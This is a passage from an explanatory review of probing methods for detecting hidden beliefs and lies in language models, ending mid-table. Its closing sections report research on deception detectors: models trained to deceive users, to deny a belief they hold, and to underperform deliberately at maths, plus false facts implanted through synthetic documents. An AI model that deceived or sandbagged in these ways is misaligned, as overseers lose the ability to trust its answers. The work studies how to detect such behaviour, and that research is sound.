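Difficulty is one case of a more general problem with pooled scores. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (*Confidence Without Cause*, 2026) trained a probe to predict whether changing an irrelevant detail in a physics problem would lower Qwen2.5-7B's confidence in the correct answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.820 on 15 new groups of problems, but only 0.67 to 0.69 within each of the two kinds of detail in those groups. One kind had affected the model much more often than the other in the earlier data, so a probe could predict well just by telling the two kinds apart.

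### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

The strongest evidence that models hold factual knowledge they don't express comes from a study that built the within-question comparison into its definition. Gekhman and colleagues take all plausible answers to a question and form every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to some score, is

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

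If $K = 1$, every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, which they call perfect knowledge.

Difficulty cancels out of this measure. Suppose that a score is the sum of a part $d(q)$ that depends only on the question and a part $t(q,a)$ that also depends on the answer. For two answers $a$ and $a'$ to the same question, the difference is

$$[\,d(q) + t(q,a)\,] - [\,d(q) + t(q,a')\,] = t(q,a) - t(q,a')$$

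so the probe from the start of this section would gain nothing from knowing that a question is hard. A misplaced threshold makes no difference either, because $K$ depends only on the order of the scores.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried to keep difficulty out of the training data. If researchers simply label a model's answers as correct or wrong, most of the correct answers come from questions that are easy for the model, and most of the wrong ones come from hard questions. The probe may then learn to detect easy questions rather than correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore chose 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly when it always picked the most probable token, which suggests that most of them were easy for it. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question, which they generated by making the model's choice of tokens much more random. Each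 question appeared once with each label, so difficulty could not separate the labels.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions that are hard to guess and have a single answer, such as who wrote a certain book or which company makes a certain product. They randomly sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model. Another language model marked these answers against a reference answer, and people who checked its marking found it right more than 99% of the time. For 64% of the questions, the model had not produced the reference answer, so the researchers added it to the list. They also removed overlapping facts from the training questions so that the probe could not learn the test answers from them.

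They compared the probe with three scores from the model's output: the probability of the whole answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). P(True) was always the best of the three, but the probe beat it in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, such as a rise in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70. Llama's gap was much smaller because its P(True) ranked answers nearly as well as the probe did.

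For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the added reference answer above every incorrect one, although the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

The practical gain from the probe was much smaller. Selecting the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7% on average, while perfect selection would have reached 44.3%. With the reference answer added to the list, the highest-scoring answer was correct 32.0% of the time. Gemma had the largest gap between internal and external knowledge, but its accuracy rose only from 22.7% to 23.7% when the probe was used to select among its sampled answers.

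### The maker of the Volvo B58

One of the questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores for Gemma's six candidate answers:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
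| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma nearly always answers "BMW", and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, so by this definition Gemma knows the fact perfectly but fails to express it.

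The probe scores every candidate below 0.5, so someone who used it as a lie detector with the usual threshold would conclude that Gemma rejects "Volvo Buses" as well as "BMW". The second correct answer, "Volvo", leads "BMW Group" by only 0.015. $K$ doesn't measure the size of such margins, so a model can have perfect knowledge in this sense with only a weak and uncertain preference for the correct answers.

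P(True) doesn't suggest that Gemma secretly rejects its usual answer either. When asked to check each answer separately, Gemma gives "BMW" a 0.94 probability of being correct and "Volvo Buses" 0.98, even though the two answers are incompatible.

### A trained probe against untrained scores

This design rules out difficulty and a general lean towards "true" or "false" as explanations of the gap. It also guards against unlucky choices of tokens, since the output scores cover whole answers. But the comparison still favours the probe, which was trained on 2,000 questions of the same four types as the test questions, each with a labelled correct and incorrect answer. The three output scores involved no training, and the model was asked for P(True) in only one way.

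Training can make a large difference here, as it did for GPT2-XL in *Cognitive Dissonance*. Mishra and colleagues tried a simpler remedy in their physics experiment. They trained a classifier on the same labels as their probe but gave it only the uncertainty of the model's next token. It reached an AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.760 for the probe, which is too small a difference to show a clear advantage. A similar classifier that combined P(True) with the probability of the answer might reduce the gap in Gekhman and colleagues' study, and it would count as an output score under their definition.

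The training pairs may also have let the probe use likelihood as a shortcut, because the correct answers were the model's most probable ones and the wrong answers came from highly random sampling. But likelihood can't explain why the probe ranked first some answers that the model almost never writes, and scoring answers by their probability alone worked much worse than using the probe.

Differences in wording are harder to rule out. The correct training answers matched the reference answers exactly, so they were tidy, standard names. Very random sampling may have produced wrong answers that were less tidy. The reference answers that the researchers added to the test lists were also standard names, which may have helped the probe rank them first. Adding false but equally tidy names to those lists, such as the reference answers to other questions, would test this.

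Gekhman and colleagues intended their definition of knowledge to average over all ways of wording a question, but they used only one wording to save compute. Rewording a question can greatly affect a model's grasp of a fact, so some of the hidden knowledge they found may be specific to the wording they used.

Part of the gap still seems to be real. The probe had access to the test facts only through the model, yet it ranked the answers better than any of the output scores tested. These models probably contain some information about correct answers that they don't use well when they write, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

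### Failing to retrieve an answer and believing the contrary

Hidden knowledge in this sense falls well short of hidden belief. To score "Volvo Buses", the researchers insert it after the question and run the model on the combined text. They score "BMW" in a separate run. When Gemma answers "BMW" on its own, "Volvo Buses" is not in its input, and it need not have considered that answer. The ranking exists only after the researchers compare the results of several runs.

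The study therefore compares recognising an answer with producing one. People also find it easier to recognise a name than to recall it. Someone who can't remember who makes a certain bus may guess BMW, then pick Volvo Buses from a list. They had information that would have led to the right answer, but it would be wrong to say they believed "not BMW" when they guessed. The stated answer and the ranking belong to different contexts, so premise 2 of the inference to hidden belief fails.

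Gekhman and colleagues make a related distinction themselves. They note that a model may represent that a particular answer is wrong without knowing the right one, and that success in classifying single statements may come from a representation of uncertainty. The reverse also holds, because a model can favour the right answer slightly without treating the wrong one as false. At least four states can lie behind a wrong answer, and a probe that worked perfectly would give different readings for them:

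| State of the model | Ranking of the possible answers | Probe's score for the answer given |
|---|---|---|
| It has no information and guesses | close to random | low or uncertain |
| It recognises the right answer but fails to produce it | right answer first | lower than for the right answer, but not necessarily low |
| It sincerely holds a false belief | its own answer first | high |
| It believes that its answer is false | right answer usually first | low |

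A probe that detects difficulty gives a low score in the first case, which an auditor may mistake for the fourth. A good ranking of answers rules out guessing, but the second and fourth cases can still look alike. Asking the model to choose between the two answers can help distinguish them. A model that merely failed to retrieve "Volvo Buses" should tend to choose it when shown both names, whereas a model that was hiding it would have a reason to keep choosing "BMW".

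Questions that the model reliably answers correctly under ordinary conditions are more informative than obscure ones. If the model answers such a question falsely elsewhere, difficulty is a poor explanation for a low probe score, and the model is less likely to have failed to retrieve the answer. Gekhman and colleagues chose questions that are hard to guess, and the models answered only about a fifth of them correctly. These questions suited a search for unused knowledge, but when a probe and an answer disagree on them, a failure to retrieve the answer is a more likely explanation than a contrary belief.

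## Information the probe can read but the model does not use

Levinstein and Herrmann separate accurate readings from beliefs with the example of someone who earns money by forecasting share prices and whose only source of advice is an uncle who is nearly always wrong. The forecaster does well by predicting the opposite of whatever the uncle predicts. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions.

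The forecaster is like a probe and the uncle is like a model. A probe uses anything in the activations that helps it match the labels, whether or not the model uses it. If the uncle is wrong about 80% of shares, the forecaster who reverses his predictions is right about 80% of them and contradicts him every time. An auditor who compared the two might conclude that the uncle knows the truth and hides it, but the money he loses suggests that he believes what he says.

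Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from a model's activations. The model uses that information if its later computations, and therefore its output, depend on it. A probe's accuracy shows only that the information is decodable, but premise 4 of the inference to hidden belief also requires that the model use it.

### Conditions for representation and belief

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), proposes three conditions for saying that a model's activations represent a property of its input:

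1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

The misrepresentation condition is meant to explain a model's errors. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an activation can represent the wrong part of speech and the rest of the model then uses that representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) includes close equivalents of the information and use conditions but leaves out misrepresentation.

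The reversed forecasts carry information about share prices, but the uncle doesn't use them, so they fail Harding's second condition. Herrmann and Levinstein, the philosophers behind the uncle example, later proposed four conditions for beliefs in particular in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The table pairs each one with the kind of test that bears on it.

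| Condition | What it requires | Relevant test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | Accuracy on well-known facts |
| Coherence | The readings fit together across negations, combinations and rewordings | Negated, compound and reworded statements |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works for different subjects | Transfer to new datasets |
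| Use | The model relies on the representation as it would on a belief when producing its output | Changing the activations and observing the output |

High accuracy on held-out statements therefore supports only one of the four conditions, the one that corresponds to Harding's information condition. A probe could also pass every negation and transfer test in the earlier sections even if the model does not use the information the probe reads.

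It is hard to test whether a model uses a belief, because a belief doesn't determine an answer by itself. With grammar, the expected effect is clear, since changing the activation at "People" from plural to singular should make the model more likely to continue with "is" than with "are". But an honest model and a deceptive one can hold the same belief and give opposite answers. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore also consider tasks where a belief matters indirectly. In one imagined example, it is raining and the model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it recommend the newspaper, the model was probably using that information as a belief.

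### When the probe does the work

A probe may also compute something the model has not. Suppose the activation at the end of "37 + 15 = 52" encodes the three numbers but not whether the sum is correct. A flexible probe, such as a small neural network, could learn to add the first two numbers and compare the result with the third. It would then classify sums accurately even though the model never checked them. A linear probe would be less accurate, because correct totals lie between those that are too low and those that are too high, and a single threshold can't separate the correct totals from both groups.

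Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They then calculated

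$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's success is weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

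*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks don't resemble natural language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe memorises the label for each word. Selectivity has nevertheless remained a common baseline, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends it for judging whether activations encode a property.

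Truth probes need a different control. A more useful one would give each city a random label shared by all statements about it. A probe that did well on this task could also have learned which cities appeared mostly in true training statements. If every statement had its own random label instead, any probe would score about 50% on new statements, because nothing it learned in training would apply to them.

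### A control that shuffles labels within positions

More recent controls target a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on each question twice, once with a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and once with an instruction to answer directly. They then copied one activation at a time from the reasoning into the direct run. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" otherwise, and trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activation.

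Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. To measure this effect, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. This kept each position's success rate but randomized which questions the successes belonged to. Averaged over 25 tasks, the AUROC fell from 0.836 with the real labels to 0.552 with the shuffled ones in Llama, and from 0.796 to 0.532 in Qwen. Position therefore explains little of the probe's success.

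However, this control doesn't rule out question difficulty as an explanation. On an easy question, activations at many positions may recover the answer. Shuffling labels between questions destroys this pattern, so a probe that only recognised easy questions would also beat the control. Comparing activations that recover the answer with ones that don't, within the same chain of thought, would avoid this problem.

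Even a control that ruled out every such shortcut would show only what information the activations contain. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations.

### Removing a direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing information and checking whether the model did worse. Their method has five steps:

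1. Train a linear probe to confirm that the information is decodable.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its direction too, repeating until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let the model continue from the changed activations and measure its performance.
5. Repeat the experiment with the same number of random directions, since any removal may do some damage.

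If $\hat{w}$ is a probe's direction scaled to length 1, removing it means computing

$$h' = h - (\hat{w} \cdot h)\,\hat{w}$$

The new activation has a reading of zero along $\hat{w}$ and is otherwise unchanged. The table shows how removal affected BERT's word predictions, which were 94% correct beforehand.

| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
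|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Whether a word begins a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could detect the beginning of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% from guessing, yet removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removal hurt performance. They conclude that a probe's success doesn't show that later parts of the model use the information.

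The evidence that BERT did use grammatical relations is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had removed 738 directions from activations that contain only 768 numbers. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three. They then tried two more precise methods, which removed at most 45 directions.

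For grammatical relations, one of these methods lowered word accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5% and the other lowered it to 86.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at about 94%. BERT seems to use the information, but the drop is 7 to 15 percentage points rather than the original 87. A truth probe usually reads a single direction, so removing that direction should cause less unrelated damage.

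### Adding a direction

Researchers can also push an activation along a direction instead of removing it:

$$h' = h + a\,\hat{w}$$

where $a$ sets the strength of the push. This is called steering. Marks and Tegmark's interventions on true-or-false judgments were of this kind. If the answers change systematically, the model responds to the direction. But a direction derived from likelihood also shifted the answers considerably in their experiment, so a change in the answers doesn't show that the direction represents truth.

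Removing the information tests whether the model's ordinary answers depend on it, while steering tests whether the answers can respond to a change. A model might respond to strong steering along a direction that hardly varies in ordinary text.

The best direction for reading a property may also be a poor one for steering. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is $\tau + n$, where $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $n$ is random noise. The second is $n$. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves $\tau$ exactly. But true and false statements differ on average only in the first number, so pushing along the probe's direction (1, −1) also changes a number that is unrelated to truth.

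Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared a range of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones, $\Sigma_W$ describes how the activations vary within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction corrects for this variation, as the probe did in the example. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the plain mean difference, $\Delta\mu$.

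A stronger push along any direction has larger effects overall, so they compared all directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same small amount. They measured the effect on TruthfulQA as the change in the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the best false one.

For truthfulness, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.97, but directions closer to the mean difference worked better for steering. The table shows how far a direction near the best probe moved the answers, as a percentage of how far the mean difference moved them. In the main experiment, the steering prompts contained an instruction that the probe's texts lacked. The last column comes from a repeat that used the same text format for both.

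| Model | Main experiment | Same text format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64% | 130% |

Gemma reached 130% because removing the instruction weakened the mean difference more than it weakened the probe's direction. The mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19, and the probe direction's fell from about 0.36 to 0.25. Even in Gemma, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. For sentiment, the best probes at first steered about as well as the mean difference, but Sadeghi and Becker attribute this largely to using different texts for probing and steering.

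These results cover single directions, and the truthfulness results come only from TruthfulQA. A change in the model's margin between two answers may not change which answer it gives. Still, the results fit Ying and colleagues' finding that domain-specific directions steered better than the general direction that detected falsehoods best.

A weak effect from steering with a probe's own weights is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores the information, so researchers should also try steering with the mean difference. But successful steering with the mean difference doesn't validate a probe that points in a different direction. In the truthfulness and sentiment tests, the cosine between the mean difference and directions near the best probe was only 0.25 to 0.46.

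Mehrafarin and Konstas also found a difference that a probe could read but that gave little control over the model's answers. A single probe per task could distinguish recovering from failed activations. For each question, they also built a direction from that question's own recovering and failed activations, labelled using the known correct answer. Turning the direct prompt's last activation towards this direction raised Llama's average accuracy from 46% to 85%, but turning it towards the average of these directions over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46%.

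### When an intervention misleads

An intervention can push activations outside the model's normal range, and the model may then fail only because its later layers have never processed anything similar. Turning Llama's last prompt activation once towards the average of a question's recovering activations raised accuracy from 46% to 80%. Doing the same at every generated token lowered it to 6%. The repeated intervention had probably disrupted the model's ability to write an answer, but someone who saw only that result might think the direction carried misleading information.

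Steering along random directions helps to detect such damage and also shows how easily an answer changes. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards treating questions as unanswerable, the share of "I don't know" replies rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the models had been wrong and inconsistent, but by only 2 to 5 points where they had been wrong but consistent. Random steering with the same side effect on neutral text raised the share by 1 to 9 points on the inconsistent questions. An uncertain answer may thus change under almost any steering, so the effect of a truth direction should clearly exceed that of random ones.

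Null results are ambiguous too, because a model may carry the same information along several pathways and give the same answer when one is removed. Suppose two copies of a verdict each add 2 to the answer margin, so that YES leads by 4. Removing one copy reduces the lead to 2, and the model still answers YES. The smaller margin shows that the model used the removed copy, but a test that measures only accuracy would miss this. If the remaining copy fully compensates for the missing one, even the margin stays the same.

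A model could realistically hold several copies of the information about whether a statement is true. Ying and colleagues found five perpendicular directions that each separated true from false statements across domains, so removing only one would leave four. Retraining a probe after each removal finds other copies at the same layer and token position, but not those elsewhere. The model may also have used the information before the layer where the researchers removed it. Elazar and colleagues give this explanation for why removing phrase boundaries did no harm. A null result is therefore most convincing when the researchers removed the information at many layers and positions, measured margins as well as answers, and showed that the same method changes the answers when it removes something the model is known to use.

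### What the results imply for a disagreement

A convincing null result would undermine the case for hidden belief in that context. If a model answers "true", a probe reads "false", and nothing the model does depends on what the probe reads, then the reading is like the reversed share forecasts. A positive result supports use, but the direction of the change matters as well. Three explanations of this disagreement predict different effects:

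| How the model treats the information | Pushing the reading towards "true" | Pushing it further towards "false" |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the information | It still answers "true" | It still answers "true" |
| It uses the information honestly, but other influences outweigh it | It still answers "true" | It may switch to "false" |
| It asserts the opposite of what it represents | It switches to "false" | It still answers "true" |

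Most steering experiments test whether the model's answers move in the direction of the push. If they do, the answers normally follow the information, and a disagreement is more likely to come from another influence on the answer, such as a preference for one word, than from a lie. The table also assumes that a lying model reverses its belief. A model that always denies deleting a file, whether or not it did, would seem to ignore the information. Researchers would then have to look for the information's effect on other behavior, such as attempts to restore the file.

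Even clear evidence that a model uses information may not show that the model believes it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, note that people can accept a claim as a basis for action without believing it, as a lawyer may do with a client's innocence. Acceptance also guides behaviour, covers many subjects and is fairly coherent, so it could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. But acceptance changes with what is at stake, whereas belief should respond to evidence and stay stable across contexts. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to distinguish the two, and recommend observing the model's behaviour while varying the evidence and the practical stakes.

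## Controls that a claim of divergence needs

Each confound predicts something that a hidden belief does not, so researchers can test for the confounds one at a time. The eight controls below start with ones that use already recorded scores and end with ones that require new prompts or changes to the model's activations.

| Control | Explanation it excludes | Result that defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|
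| Confident disagreement on both sides | Measurement error and uncertainty | At least one of the two readings is usually close to its threshold |
| Comparison with the best calibrated score from the model's own output | A misplaced answer threshold or a preference for one word | The recalibrated output score agrees with the probe |
| Text and difficulty baselines | Clues in the wording, and differences between easy and hard questions | A classifier without access to the model's activations does as well as the probe |
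| Whole topics and templates held out | A property that matches truth only in the training data | The probe falls to the level of the baselines on new topics or prompt wordings |
| Negation and paraphrase | Word associations and sensitivity to wording | The probe gives a claim and its negation the same verdict, or rewording the claim changes either reading |
| Truth set against likelihood and compliance | A probe that detects probable or obedient answers | The probe ranks a probable or obedient falsehood above the truth |
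| The same context for both readings | A claim that the model treats differently in two prompts | The disagreement disappears when both readings come from one prompt |
| Intervention | Information that the model does not use | Changing the reading affects the model's output no more than a random change with the same side effects |

The baselines, the held-out data and the tests against likelihood and compliance apply to the whole probe. If it fails any of them, none of its disagreements count as evidence. The controls for confidence, recalibration, negation, paraphrase and context apply to single items, so they remove only some disagreements. Intervening along directions for rival properties, such as likelihood, also changes models' answers, so researchers have to exclude those properties before the intervention.

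### Choices that can change the result

Comparing a probe with the model's output is fair only if the output score gets the same labelled examples as the probe and a threshold fitted to the prompt in use. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a threshold fitted under one phrasing gave 77–83% accuracy under phrasings with similar margins, but only 63–75% where the margins differed by two standard deviations. An auditor who reused an old threshold could therefore report disagreements that refitting it would remove.

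Text baselines are most informative on items whose wording doesn't hint at the answer. In the same experiments, some wrong conclusions differed from the right one only in who did what. On those, a probe had an AUROC of 0.592 when given only the conclusion and 0.915 when also given the premises. On conclusions made wrong by a negation, the probe reached 0.933 without the premises. Averaging over both kinds would hide how much the probe's success depended on the premises.

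*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how much the choice of template can matter. The probes it examines are meant to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers build them by taking the average activation on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtracting the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and combined them into 36 pairs around identical tasks. With one pair, the probe's score rose with model size (a correlation of 0.94 across four Qwen2.5 models). With another pair, which differed only in the wording of the ordinary prompt, the score fell (−0.82). Testing more items under one template would not have helped, because the models' ranking changed between templates. Researchers build some truth probes the same way, so a held-out test should include several templates.

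Scores also depend on details that papers seldom report. Noël compared 12 versions of the procedure that all fitted the published description but differed in choices such as which layers to include and how to treat line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variation in scores, more than any other single factor and roughly ten times as much as the differences between models. An auditor should therefore use separate items to fix the layer, prompts and thresholds before looking at any disagreements, and report all three settings.

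### A worked audit

In a hypothetical example, an auditor asks a model 1,000 yes/no questions and compares its answers with those of a probe that has passed the tests on held-out data, likelihood and compliance. The two disagree on 220 questions, the number expected from independent error rates of 10% and 15% even if the model has no hidden beliefs.

| Step | Disagreements left | Likely explanation of those removed |
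|---|---|---|
| All items | 220 | |
| Keep items where both readings are confident | 90 | noise or uncertainty |
| Refit the answer threshold | 50 | a lean towards one answer |
| Negate and paraphrase each claim | 25 | sensitivity to wording |
| Take both readings from the same prompt | 15 | a difference in context |

The auditor then repeats these steps, replacing the probe with a baseline classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text of each question and some measures of its difficulty. Eight of the baseline's disagreements with the model survive. These eight are not evidence of what the model represents, because the baseline has no access to the activations. A similar number of the probe's 15 may have the same causes.

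The best estimate for the group is an excess of 7 items in 1,000, and even that is uncertain. If the probe and the baseline left disagreements at the same rate, and the two counts varied independently, the 23 surviving disagreements would still split at least 15 to 8 in the probe's favour about one time in ten. With 10,000 items and the same proportions, the split would be 150 to 80, which would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

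With that larger sample, the auditor could claim that, for questions of this kind in this context, the model's activations contain information that contradicts some of its answers and isn't explained by its output scores or by the wording and difficulty of the questions. If an intervention on the surviving items changed the model's output clearly more than interventions along random directions did, the auditor could add that the model uses this information. The direction of the change would help show whether other influences had outweighed the model's verdict or the model had reversed it.

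The figures support much less about a single item. Only 7 of the 15 are in excess of the baseline, so the chance that any one of them involves more than wording or difficulty is a little under half. The chance of a hidden belief is lower still, because some of the 7 may come from an untested confound. Von Klinski and colleagues found such a confound in Gemma 4, where a probe passed all three of their confound tests and still ranked role-played falsehoods above the truth. The auditor could reasonably study the item further, for example by checking whether the model relies on the fact in other tasks, but the audit does not justify reporting that the model believes the opposite of its answer.

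### Why examples of deception need claims about belief

Even if a probe passes every control, researchers may not know how often it is right about the model's beliefs. To measure that, they need cases where they know what the model believes without consulting the probe. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks such cases for strategic deception, where a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Whether a false statement is strategic deception depends on what the model believed and wanted, so labeling it deceptive requires a claim about the model's beliefs. The paper describes three ways such labels can be wrong.

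A false answer may be a learned reflex rather than an attempt to influence what the listener believes. For example, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell a reflex from a strategy, researchers have to vary what the listener seems to believe and observe whether the model's behaviour changes.

The model's answer may also be fiction. In a scenario from MASK, a test of honesty in language models, a guard at a secret facility has to tell the President whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the guard's reply but also described his posture and steady voice, which suggests that it was writing a story. MASK would still count the reply as dishonest, because it contradicts a fact in the prompt.

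The prompt may instead have changed the model's belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. But in the MASK scenarios, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always restored its usual identity. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its false statement was sincere.

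Inferring beliefs is harder with language models than with animals. If we know what an animal wants and see what it does, we can often work out what it believes. A language model's goals are uncertain too, and in a conversation it only makes statements. When two statements conflict, it isn't obvious which one expresses the belief. Smith and colleagues therefore see promise in studying models that act, for example by writing and running software.

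Another proposed test uses games in which lying sometimes helps a player win. Two equally capable players should each win half the time. If one player receives a lie detector and starts to win more often, the detector is useful, and nobody has had to label any lies. However, the detector may have learned only which role a player has, and a better win rate would not show that any particular reading was correct.

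A lie-detection researcher was more hopeful in a reply to Google DeepMind's forum post about the paper. The researcher agreed that the work is difficult but argued that researchers can measure a model's belief in many factual statements. They should therefore look for statements that the model believes to be false, the researcher suggested, whether or not it means to deceive. Smith and colleagues had considered this target, which is broader than strategic deception, and accept that examples would be easier to find. But a "known falsehood" is still a statement that contradicts a belief, so using the label also requires evidence of what the model believes.

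### Checking beliefs without relying on a probe

The reply gives Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, as a model of how to gather that evidence. They implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and looked for three signs of belief:

- The model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven.
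- It defends the fact when challenged.
- Its activations for the false claim resemble those for true statements, as measured by a truth probe.

Facts implanted by a system prompt met the first condition but often failed the second, because the model gave them up under pressure. Facts implanted by training on 40,000 synthetic documents usually met both, unless they contradicted basic knowledge. An ordinary truth probe classified most claims as true with either method. It therefore missed a difference that four turns of debate revealed, so researchers cannot use such a probe alone to establish what a model believes.

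The opposite error is also possible. Slocum and colleagues trained a second kind of probe to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, it distinguished most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. They warn that this does not show that the model disbelieved the falsehoods, since the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary text, and the probe may have detected a trace of that difference.

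A model's behaviour can also be inconsistent from one context to another. A model trained to believe gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A behavioural check therefore has to resemble the context in which the probe and the answer disagree.

Dingeto checks a reading of a model's knowledge by removing that specific knowledge through unlearning and measuring again. The method adapts a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. It gives the model a question with several candidate answers and uses the activations to identify which one the model recognises as correct, without a set of labelled truths. Recognition scores stayed between 0.85 and 0.93 under every form of concealment tested. After unlearning, they fell to the level of questions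 the model had never been able to answer.

That drop is good evidence that the scores depend on what the model knows and not just on the wording of the candidates. It isn't evidence of a contrary belief, because a model that recognises the right answer but failed to retrieve it should also score highly. Researchers using this method therefore need a separate reason to suspect concealment.

### Models built to lie

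Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, made the most direct attempt to produce lies where the model's belief is known. They wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions under that prompt, and had another model edit them for consistency. They then removed the prompt and trained the original model on the edited responses. This produced 13 models of seven types, all based on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B. One type treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately makes mistakes in mathematics when the question is in English.

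These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in it they mention the belief they then deny. Cooney and colleagues discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. The models had been trained on examples of such reasoning and might have been imitating it, so the researchers also tested the belief on new tasks. For instance, they asked for a translation into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on the belief in 60% of cases with Qwen 3.5 and 78% with Qwen 3.6. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. Cooney and colleagues did not expect 100%, because the new tasks made the belief relevant without requiring it.

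They compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers accepted, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives median balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
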